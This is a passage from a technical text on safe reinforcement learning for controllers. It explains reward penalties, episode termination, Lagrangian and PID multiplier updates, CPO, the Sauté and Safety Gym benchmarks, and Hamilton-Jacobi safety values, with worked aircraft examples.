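The method can still work when the dynamics are random. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, cite a theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions. If at least one policy stays safe with probability one, some modified reward has an optimal policy that is safe and earns as much of the original reward as any safe policy can. A finite problem has a smallest nonzero risk, so the penalty only has to be large enough to deter that risk. With continuous controls, an aircraft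 may be able to make the risk arbitrarily small without reaching zero, and the break-even formula then sets no upper limit on the penalty needed. The designer would have to penalise the risky manoeuvre itself as well as the stall.

Gusts can remove the safe policy altogether. Suppose that the cautious climb now stalls with probability 0.00001 per step, and that a third, timid climb earns only 0.5 per step and stalls with probability 0.000001. Each policy's value depends on the penalty:

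| Penalty | Aggressive | Cautious | Timid | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 50.0 | Aggressive |
| 1,000 | 19.1 | 98.9 | 49.9 | Cautious |
| 100,000 | −8,899 | 1.0 | 40.1 | Timid |

The aggressive climb has the highest value when the penalty is below about 104, and the timid one does when it is above about 56,000. Every increase in the penalty lowers the value of all three policies and can change which is best, so no penalty is simply "large enough". The penalty sets the trade-off between risk and performance. A designer who sets it at 100,000 accepts a climb half as rewarding in return for a tenth of the stall risk, and may not have intended to. Massiani and colleagues also expect that penalising failure can make the policy worse at its task when disturbances leave no guaranteed safe set, a case outside their assumptions. A penalty also cannot by itself hold the risk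 at a chosen nonzero limit, because it fixes how much a stall reduces the return, not how many stalls occur.

### Choosing the size during training

Researchers have long tried to avoid setting such numbers by hand. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) studied a controller that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. The method adds a penalty to the predicted cost, in proportion to the model's uncertainty, and leaves the reward unchanged. After each episode, the algorithm raises the penalty's scale factor κ in proportion to how far the true cost exceeded the limit, or lowers it if the cost was below the limit.

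They compared this rule with fixed values of κ. On 100 random grid worlds, the adaptive version came close to the best possible return and never used a policy that broke the limit. With κ fixed at zero, the algorithm also approached the best return but broke the limit more often than any other version. Fixed values above zero gave lower returns and still produced violations, because a value that was too small for one grid was too large for another. Results were similar for a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The robot broke the limit when κ was fixed at low values, and the highest value, 10, largely prevented it from learning to run. With the adaptive version, it broke the limit in about 2 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method without a learned model, reached a similar return after 1,000 episodes and broke the limit in 108 of them. In a car-racing task with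 a limit of zero, however, even the adaptive version broke the limit in 93 of 200 episodes.

Later work returned to penalties on the reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy minimise the chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task reward. In their setting there is no discounting and every run eventually ends. They define the diameter D as the longest expected time to the end of a run, and the controllability C as the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. The penalty must exceed

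(R_max − R_min) × D / C

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. When actions have little influence on the outcome, C is close to zero and the penalty becomes very large, in line with the break-even formula for rare stalls.

D and C are too hard to measure in practice, so the algorithm sets the penalty to V_max − V_min, the difference between the highest and lowest values the critic has produced so far. In tests with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards, the policies learned the task and avoided the hazards, while earlier constrained methods often hit them.

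The shortcut leaves out C, which matters when failures are rare. The running example uses discounting, so the theorem does not cover it, but the arithmetic still illustrates the problem. For the original aggressive climb, the rule gives a penalty of about 109, just above the break-even figure of 102. If the stall probability falls to 0.0001, the rule gives about 119, but the break-even penalty rises to 1,920, so the algorithm would keep the dangerous climb.

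Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, based the penalty on how the policy behaves near unsafe states. A yes-or-no cost carries no information about the surrounding states, so an algorithm has to visit many unsafe states to learn where they are. Their method samples points in a small region around an unsafe state and counts how often the policy would choose the action that caused the violation. If it would do so at 30 points out of 100, the penalty is 0.3. These checks need only the policy network and no further simulated collisions. In robot navigation, the trained policies entered far fewer unsafe states. However, the designer must already know roughly which actions are dangerous and in which states. For an aircraft, pulling the nose up near the stall angle is obviously dangerous, but dangerous combinations of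 sideslip and roll rate are harder to list.

### Ending the episode can reward a crash

Many simulators end the episode at a violation instead of subtracting a penalty. Whether this discourages the violation depends on the sign of the rewards the aircraft would otherwise have collected.

Suppose an aircraft has to follow a path and receives a reward of −1 per step for its tracking error. With γ = 0.99, flying forever gives a return of −1/0.01 = −100. Crashing on the first step gives a return of −1, because no further errors accumulate, so an algorithm that maximises return will learn to crash at once. Adding a crash penalty P changes the return from crashing to −1 − 0.99P, which is below −100 only when P exceeds 100. The threshold is the same for a later crash, because the delay discounts the penalty and the avoided errors equally.

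Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a four-state example. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an unsafe state is one step from the start, while the goal is two steps from the start. If entering the unsafe state also gives a reward of −1, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the run with a total reward of −1 instead of −2.

A designer can also fix the problem by adding a constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, this does not affect the choice of policy, since all policies receive the same amount. When a violation ends the episode, the constant becomes a bonus for staying in flight. A bonus of b per step has a discounted total of b/(1 − γ) over an unlimited flight, and a crash forfeits all the bonuses that would have followed. This affects the choice of policy exactly as a crash penalty of b/(1 − γ) would. In the climbing example, adding 1.02 to every reward has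 the same effect as a penalty of 102.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a general form of this result. Its method discounts more heavily at each violation, as if the run might have ended there, so adding a constant to the reward adds a multiple of the probability of surviving to a random stopping time. For a control cost f between 0 and 1, the reward 1 − f therefore includes an incentive to survive that −f lacks, although the two rewards look equivalent.

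### Time limits are not failures

Most training episodes also end at a time limit. The learning target must then still include the critic's estimate of future value (called bootstrapping), whereas there is no future value after a real failure.

Confusing stalls with timeouts does more harm when stalls carry a penalty. Suppose that the stall penalty is 110, slightly above break-even, and that episodes stop after 1,000 steps. When the program handles timeouts correctly, the cautious climb is worth 100 and the aggressive one 99.3. Now suppose that it uses one "done" signal for stalls and timeouts and applies the penalty to both. The critic's input does not include the elapsed time, so the loss is spread over the whole climb. Every cautious episode reaches the time limit and receives the penalty. Of the aggressive episodes, 63% stall first, but they receive the same penalty as a timeout. The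 cautious climb now appears to be worth about 81 and the aggressive one about 89, so the algorithm selects the aggressive climb.

If the task itself has a deadline, such as reaching a waypoint within a minute, the episode truly ends at the deadline. The designer should then include the remaining time in the state, so that the critic can value the same position differently depending on how much time is left.

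### Termination in proportion to the violation

Ending the episode at the first violation treats a slight exceedance like a crash. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replace this with a probability of termination that grows with the size of the violation. They call the method Constraints as Terminations. At each step the algorithm computes

δ = the largest, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

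where cᵢ is the amount by which the state or action exceeds limit i, and mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit. The designer sets pᵢ, the highest termination probability that the constraint can cause. The algorithm then multiplies the reward and all future value by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving and does not reset, so the algorithm can also learn how to recover.

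Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton metres and applies 3.5. If the largest recent violation is 1.0 and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ is 0.125, and a state otherwise worth 100 falls to 87.5. If the joint exceeds the limit by the same amount on every step, a policy that earns 1 per step falls from 100 to 6.5. The loss is proportional to the state's value, so the designer does not have to match a penalty to the size of the rewards. As training reduces the violations, mᵢ shrinks, which keeps δ from becoming negligible for small violations. The method requires non-negative rewards, since otherwise termination would again be a benefit.

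The researchers trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraints. They set pᵢ to 1 for body or knee collisions and excessive foot forces. For other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore at first. In simulation on flat ground, the policy's total tracking reward was 683, and it exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their implementation of P3O, an earlier constrained method, had a reward of 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The reward was zero both for plain early termination, which ends the future reward at any violation, and for a version that set every pᵢ to 1. A robot that has not yet learned to walk always violates some constraint, so these versions probably never received any reward to learn from.

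The team then tested the policies on the real robot with stairs, a slope and a 24-centimetre platform, making 40 attempts at each obstacle. The standard version succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It often would not climb the stairs sideways, where it succeeded in only 43% of attempts. Another version also treated the commanded speed as a constraint, so that standing still counted as a violation. It succeeded in 91% of attempts overall and 85% on the sideways stairs, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Designers therefore still trade safety against task performance when they choose the constraints and the values of pᵢ. Even setting pᵢ = 1 only makes a violation worthless during training and does not prevent the action in service.

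Because δ depends on a maximum, only the worst violation at each step affects it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which applies the method to a lunar robot, points out that several simultaneous violations are penalized no more than the worst of them alone. An aircraft that is already well above its permitted angle of attack could therefore exceed its sideslip limit without further penalty. The maximum also lets the designer add constraints without their combined effect overwhelming the reward.

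Termination also cannot replace a limit on total cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* proves this for a version in which a run with a total violation of G keeps a fraction e⁻ᴳ of its value. A run with a total of 10 keeps 0.005% of its value and one with a total of 20 keeps almost nothing, so doubling the total from 10 to 20 adds almost no penalty. Quantities that accumulate, such as fuel use or metal fatigue, need a separate limit.

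### Capturing a tumbling satellite

A different weakness appeared in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, October 2026), a simulation-only study that trained one policy to approach a piece of tumbling debris, press it between two robot arms and stop its rotation. The policy does not know the mass of the debris and must hold the spacecraft almost still during the capture, at no more than 0.01 metres per second.

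During the approach, the spacecraft moves at about 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds that limit by 0.09, and this excess becomes the running maximum mᵢ. During capture, a harmful drift might exceed the limit by only 0.01. With pᵢ = 0.25, the termination probability is then 0.25 × 0.01/0.09, or about 0.03, so the constraint has almost no effect during capture, when it is needed.

The researchers replaced the constraint with two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second applies throughout, and the limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms touch the debris. The second constraint has a pᵢ of 0.5 and its own running maximum, which now covers only violations during contact. The same drift gives a termination probability of about 0.5. An aircraft controller that handles both descent and landing would need a similar split for its sink rate, because a normal descent is far faster than a safe touchdown.

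The full design succeeded in 995 of 1,000 random trials. The debris never struck the body of the spacecraft, and the arms exceeded their force limit on 0.27% of control steps. In the five failures, the arms held the debris but had not fully stopped its rotation. The team also trained a policy with a single constraint. The constraint's limit tightened on contact, but it kept one running maximum for both phases. This policy succeeded in only 23.8% of trials. It almost always caught and held the debris but left too much motion at the end, as the calculation predicts.

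When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raised the maximum tumbling rate on each axis from 0.25 to 0.65 radians per second, well beyond the training range, success fell to 79.8%. There were still no collisions with the spacecraft's body, but the policy exceeded the tight limit on the spacecraft's own rotation on 38% of control steps, up from 3%. They offer no worst-case guarantee. They also used a safeguard other than termination, scaling the arm commands almost to zero at long range, regardless of the policy's output, so that the arm could not reach out early and pull the debris towards the spacecraft.

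## Keeping reward and violations apart with constrained optimisation

A fixed penalty cannot hold the risk at a chosen level. In constrained optimisation, the designer instead sets the permitted amount of violation, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight that produces it. To do this, the algorithm has to measure violations separately from reward.

### A value function for cost

In a CMDP, each step has a reward r and a cost c, and every policy has a value function for each. V_R(s) is the expected return from state s. The cost value function V_C(s) is the expected discounted sum of future costs, and it has its own Bellman equation:

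V_C(s) = E[ c + γ_c V_C(s′) ]

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. If J_R and J_C are the averages of these two functions over the starting states, the problem is to maximise J_R while keeping J_C at or below a limit d.

Suppose that a stall costs 1 in the climbing example and that the designer sets the limit d at 0.01. The cautious climb has a return of 100 and a cost of 0. The aggressive climb has a return of 109.2 and a cost of 0.090, nine times the limit. The stall cost doesn't lower the return because it isn't part of the reward. Only the cost value shows that the aggressive climb breaks the limit, so an engineer who inspected only the reward critic would prefer that climb.

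The limit applies to the average over starting states, so V_C can be far above d in some states even when the policy complies. For example, an aircraft one step from an unavoidable stall has a V_C close to 1 under any policy, but the policy can still meet the limit if flights rarely reach that state. Massiani and colleagues point out that the best policy under a nonzero limit can also depend on where flights start. If more flights begin in icing, they account for more of the permitted violations, and a risky manoeuvre in clear air may no longer be acceptable.

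### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Lagrangian methods combine the two values into one score:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or positive, and the score falls by λ for each unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the score falls without bound as λ grows. The aggressive climb scores 109.2 − 0.080λ, which is 29.1 at λ = 1,000 and −692 at λ = 10,000. If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the score never falls below the policy's return. Judging each policy by its lowest score over all multipliers therefore rules out every violating policy and ranks the rest by return.

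No algorithm can try every multiplier on every policy, so Lagrangian methods reverse the order by finding the best policy for a given multiplier, then looking for the multiplier at which that best score is lowest. For a fixed λ, the first step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Wachi and colleagues note that the value function for this reward is V_R − λV_C if reward and cost have the same discount factor.

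| Multiplier λ | Aggressive climb | Cautious climb | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109.2 | 100.0 | 109.2 |
| 50 | 105.2 | 100.5 | 105.2 |
| 102 | 101.0 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| 200 | 93.2 | 102.0 | 102.0 |

The best score reaches its minimum of 101.0 at λ = 102. This multiplier equals the break-even penalty because both are the value at which the two climbs are equally good.

The cautious climb earns a return of 100, so the controller can reach 101.0 within the limit only by mixing the two climbs. Before each flight, it randomly chooses the aggressive climb with probability 0.01/0.090, or about 11%. The average cost is then exactly 0.01, and the average return is 0.89 × 100 + 0.11 × 109.2 = 101.0. If the controller chooses at random at every step instead, it can take the aggressive action on about 10% of steps and earn the same return.

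The multiplier also measures how much the best return rises per unit increase in the cost limit. Here it is 102, so raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the best return from 101.0 to 102.0.

Few operators would want the mixed policy. On 11% of flights it uses a climb that stalls 63% of the time within 1,000 steps, and the other flights bring the average down. A designer who wants to prevent this needs a limit that applies to each flight.

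### Why the right multiplier can still give an unsafe policy

In the climbing example, the best return under the limit equals the lowest best score in the table. This equality is called strong duality, and it holds for CMDPs in general. However, training with the right multiplier may still not produce a safe policy. At λ = 102, the cautious climb, the aggressive climb and every mixture of them score 101.0, so maximising the score does not favour the mixture that meets the limit.

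Massiani and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-action example. The safe action gives no reward and does not lead to failure. The unsafe action gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, so a policy that chooses the unsafe action with probability θ has a discounted return of 0.1θ and a discounted risk of 0.1θ. With a risk limit of 0.01, the best policy has θ = 0.1.

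Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which arrives one step later and so counts for 0.01p. The score becomes

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

The best policy always takes the unsafe action if p is below 10 and never takes it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of θ scores zero, including θ = 1, which always fails, so no penalty makes θ = 0.1 the unique optimum.

Strong duality guarantees only that at least one policy solves both the constrained problem and the penalised one. Other policies may do equally well in the penalised problem yet break the limit or earn less reward than the limit allows. Massiani and colleagues add that work on primal-dual algorithms, which adjust the policy and the multiplier together, typically assumes that the solution found meets the constraint.

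The difficulty disappears when the permitted risk is zero and a safe policy exists, because a large enough penalty makes every unsafe policy worse than the best safe one.

### Training the policy and the multiplier together

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the training loop in a general form. Each round has four steps:

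1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Estimate J_C from the recorded costs and update the multiplier. The usual rule is λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a learning rate.
3. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
4. Update the reward critic and the cost critic, each towards its own Bellman target.

The third step uses advantages. The advantage of an action is how much more reward, or cost, it leads to than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The algorithm combines the two as

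A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

and makes actions with a positive A more likely. Dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large multiplier from causing a violent change in the policy.

The SafePO software library's documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, gives typical settings of 25 for the cost limit, 0.001 for the starting multiplier and 0.035 for the learning rate. If a batch has an average cost of 50, the usual rule raises the multiplier to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. The policy update then weights reward by 0.53 and cost by 0.47.

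Some earlier methods trained a single critic on the combined reward. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier λ can change quickly. If λ jumps from 50 to 200, the aggressive climb's value after subtracting the stall penalty drops from 104.7 to 91.2. A single critic would have to learn the new value from further flights, but with two critics it can be calculated immediately as V_R − 200V_C. Separate critics also allow a longer horizon for costs than for rewards, which is usually necessary when a discounted limit applies to rare stalls.

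### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier update reacts slowly. In the climbing example, suppose η is 100 and the algorithm always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. Training starts at λ = 0 with the aggressive climb, whose cost exceeds the limit by 0.080, so λ rises by 8 per round. After 13 rounds λ reaches 104 and the algorithm switches to the cautious climb. The cost is now 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls by 1 per round. Three rounds later λ is below 102, and the algorithm returns to the aggressive climb for one round.

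From then on, the algorithm uses the aggressive climb in one round out of nine, which matches the 11% in the ideal mixture, so the average cost over these rounds meets the limit of 0.01. But each individual policy has either nine times the permitted cost or none, and the policy the designer ends up with depends on when training stops.

A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost tends to oscillate. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit. By then it is too high, and the policy keeps becoming more cautious. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, when it is too low to prevent another overshoot. Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering, where adding up past errors is called integral control. A badly tuned integral controller oscillates in the same way,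 with its output a quarter of a cycle behind the error.

They also analysed the swing as a physical oscillator, building on work by John Platt and Alan Barr from the 1980s. For a policy with a single parameter x and an excess cost g(x), the motion during training follows

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)g′(x) = 0

where α is the multiplier's learning rate and A is the damping. The damping comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. In the climbing example, both are straight-line functions of the share of aggressive flights, so A is zero and nothing damps the swing.

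Changing the learning rate helps only to a limited extent. *Lagrangian Methods*, from OmniSafe, another software library, warns that a large learning rate or starting multiplier can produce low reward, while small ones can let the policy violate the constraint. Convergence proofs have also required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that training may pass through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

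### The PID correction

Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral rule with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the old rule.

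The proportional term allows the multiplier to fall before the cost reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost drops from 60 to 30 between rounds. The old rule raises the multiplier again because 30 is still above the limit. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, the proportional term falls by 30 while the integral term rises by only 0.05, so the multiplier falls quickly. In the oscillator equation, the proportional term increases the damping from A to A + βg′(x)², where β is its strength, which gives the climbing example some damping. The derivative term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost starts to increase, even if the cost is still within the limit. The integral term is still needed to remove any violation that would otherwise persist.

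The researchers tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which contact with hazards adds cost. With the old rule, cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Proportional control damped the oscillations and kept good returns over a wide range of K_I. A high K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot in a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons.

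The right gains still depend on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward in the climbing example by 10, the break-even multiplier rises from 102 to 1,020, and a controller with the same gains responds as if its gains were a tenth as large. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient (the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises cost fastest) to the same length as the reward gradient. Learning then followed nearly the same course when they scaled the rewards up or down by a factor of 10.

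A squared penalty on the excess, (J_C − d)², also adds damping and breaks the tie between policies. At λ = 102, only a mixture with a cost of exactly 0.01 avoids the squared penalty, so that mixture now scores higher than both pure climbs. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines this "augmented Lagrangian" with a diffusion model, a network that generates actions by removing noise in stages. The method met the cost limit on every task in the paper's experiments. Comparable methods without the squared term often oscillated and kept returning to policies with high reward and high risk.

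### Limiting each policy update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep every policy close to the limit during training. It confines each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ only slightly from the current ones. Inside this region, straight-line estimates of return and cost are reasonably accurate. If x is the change in the policy's parameters, CPO solves

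maximise g·x subject to J_C − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost, H measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the region. If no step inside the region can bring the cost within the limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as far as it can. It then checks the step against the recorded data and shortens it if needed.

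In the climbing example, suppose the trust region allows the share of aggressive flights to change by at most 5 percentage points per update. Starting from the cautious climb, CPO raises the share to 5%, then 10%, then 11%, and stops there without oscillating. Starting from the aggressive climb, it needs 18 updates to reach the limit, and the policy violates the constraint until then.

The calculation is exact here because cost is linear in the share. With a neural network, the gradients come from imperfect critics, and the true cost is nonlinear, so it deviates from the linear estimate. CPO's bound on the resulting violation contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so the bound allows violations far larger than most limits.

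### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Lagrangian methods and CPO limit the average cost over many episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) instead aims to keep every episode within the limit. It adds the remaining cost budget to the state and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty once the cost exceeds the budget. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train the policy without a Lagrange multiplier.

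This makes the value function depend on how much permitted exceedance an aircraft has left, as well as on its flight condition. Two aircraft at the same speed and angle of attack now have different values if one has used up most of its permitted exceedance and the other has not. The policy can fly the aircraft with less left more cautiously, which a policy given only the flight condition cannot do.

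If a late violation matters as much as an early one, the cost budget should be undiscounted. With discounting, the remaining budget grows while no costs occur and eventually becomes large enough to allow an entire stall.

*Saute RL* compares several methods on a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. All the policies had similar task scores during training, between 2.72 and 2.96, but their safety costs differed greatly:

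| Method | Mean cost per episode | Cost that 99% of episodes did not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 |

PID control lowered the mean cost, but its worst episodes had the highest costs of any method, and a limit on the mean does not prevent such episodes. Even the Sauté policies were not perfectly safe. At least 99% of their episodes had no cost, so the mean of 0.2 comes from rare episodes with an average cost of more than 20. Unlike Stooke and colleagues, the researchers found no significant advantage of PID over the ordinary Lagrangian method, despite considerable tuning.

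### Safety Gym and the first large comparison

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure progress towards learning programs that respect safety constraints during training (OpenAI, *Safety Gym*, 2019). *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the design. Three simulated robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) each perform three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Each combination has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained environments. Another nine have no hazards and help researchers find faults in ordinary learning.

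The robots have to avoid danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one route. It reports cost separately from reward. By default, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the researchers set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode, equivalent to unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps.

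They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. PPO and TRPO both restrict how much the policy changes at each update. The figures below are averages over all 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
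| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit on average, while CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This contradicted the original CPO results. The researchers, one of whom had invented CPO, attributed the failure to approximation errors, which probably mattered more because these tasks were harder than those in earlier tests. CPO also recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so it may repeat the same error indefinitely, whereas a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost falls to the limit.

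The Lagrangian policies gave up much of their return to stay safe. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05, so the robot kept to the limit but accomplished almost nothing. The researchers used only three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, and they warned that the results did not show the best each algorithm could do. All the robots move on the ground, and a limit of 2.5% of steps is far looser than a regulator would accept for a stall.

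### Comparisons since 2025

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how well automatic updates find the right multiplier. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four involve navigation, and four require a walking or running robot to stay below a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the best return available at each cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the usual gradient update and a PID update, using ten random seeds for each.

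Each task had a tight and a loose cost limit: 10 and 25 for navigation, 25 and 400 for speed. Their results give the following numbers of tasks in which the average cost met the limit:

| Multiplier | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Gradient update | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| PID update | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No method was best throughout. Some of the failures were tiny, such as an average cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25. Others were large. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID version had a cost of 27.5. Its return was 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the gradient version, which met the limit, so choosing by return alone would have meant choosing the policy that violated it.

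The PID result is weak evidence against the method, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains. They set K_P to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues had their main successes with K_P at 0.25 and 1.

An average cost within the limit also doesn't mean that every training run stays within it. In a task where a robot has to circle inside a boundary, the PID version had an average cost of 23.4 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6.6 between seeds. If the costs are normally distributed, about 40% of such runs end above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. How much return they would lose depends on how steeply return falls as the limit is tightened. In the same task, tightening the limit has little effect on return when the limit is above 20, but lowers it steeply below that.

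Several methods from 2026 are designed to make the multiplier steadier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unexplained changes in a system and cancels them. Its multiplier follows a temporary limit that starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly towards the real limit. In the best cases on standard benchmarks, the method reduced the rate of violations by 74%, their size by 89% and average cost by 67%. By design, the temporary limit permits violations early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real aircraft.

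Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective that determines the multiplier λ. In the ordinary Lagrangian, this objective is linear in λ. For a fixed policy, the exact solution is therefore zero if the cost is below the limit and the highest allowed multiplier if it is above, which engineers call a bang-bang response. The new objective is curved, so its solution can lie in between, and a short numerical search finds it. The method met its average cost limit in all six settings of their experiments.

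Multiple constraints also interact, because each policy update affects every cost at once. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with multiple constraints and found that costs stayed reasonably steady near their limits only for a narrow range of gains, around K_I = 0.001. The robustness that Stooke and colleagues found with one constraint may therefore not carry over. A flight controller with limits on angle of attack, sideslip and structural load would face this problem, because lowering the angle of attack in a turn also changes the load, and each multiplier would react to changes caused by the others.

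## Value functions that measure safety itself

A cost value function adds up future violations, so it is zero both for an aircraft that will come within 1 degree of its stall limit and for one that will stay 10 degrees away. A safety value function distinguishes the two because it gives the smallest safety margin along the aircraft's future path. Engineers calculate it with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, named after the partial differential equation that the value satisfies in continuous time.

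### The smallest margin along the path

The designer starts with a margin function g, which is positive in safe states and negative in the failure set. On a wing that stalls at 15 degrees, g can be 15 minus the angle of attack. For a given policy, the safety value of a state is the minimum of g over all future steps. The optimal safety value is the best that any policy can achieve:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ]

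If V(s) is zero or more, some policy keeps the aircraft out of the failure set forever, so the state belongs to the viability kernel. If V(s) is negative, every policy fails. The states where V is zero form the edge of the kernel. (The "safe value function" of Massiani and colleagues is a different thing, a return with a penalty for failure.)

The diving aircraft from the first section, which loses 149 metres of height in its tightest pull-out, shows how V differs from g. Here g is the height above the ground. At 400 metres, V is 251, the height at the bottom of the pull-out. At 149 metres, V is zero. At 100 metres, g is still +100 but V is −49, so V, unlike the ordinary return, shows that the crash is unavoidable while the aircraft is still in the air.

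The calculation can also account for gusts. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game in which an opponent picks the worst disturbance at every moment, up to a set strength. A state counts as safe only if the controller can handle every such disturbance. They warn that preparing for the worst case can make the controller too cautious.

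A sum of costs can hide how deep a violation was, even when each cost is depth multiplied by time. If one flight exceeds the 12-degree limit by 1 degree for 8 seconds and another exceeds it by 8 degrees for 1 second, both total 8 degree-seconds, although only the second stalls. Their smallest margins do differ, at −1 and −8 degrees.

The safety value has the opposite limitation, because it does not reflect how long a violation lasts. Exceeding a limit by 1 degree gives a value of −1 whether the violation lasts a second or an hour. Ganai and colleagues point out that if an aircraft is already outside its limits, smaller violations after the worst one do not lower the value, so a policy that maximises it need not bring the aircraft back inside. Minimising the sum of costs does favour a return, because the sum keeps growing until the violation ends.

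### Why learning needed a discount

Like the return, the safety value of a state depends on the value of the next one:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

The smallest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the smallest future margin. Engineers traditionally solved this relation on a grid of states. Ganai and colleagues report that this method has worked in practice for systems with at most six state variables. Grids become too large for the same reason tables of values do, and a rigid aircraft has 12 state variables, not counting those for engines or actuators.

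Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with sampled flights, but the relation above is unsuitable for it because the relation has more than one solution. For an aircraft that holds a margin of 5 degrees forever, the relation becomes V = min{5, V}. The true value, 5, satisfies this, but so do 0 and −20. A critic that starts at −20 will stay there, since each update returns its current estimate.

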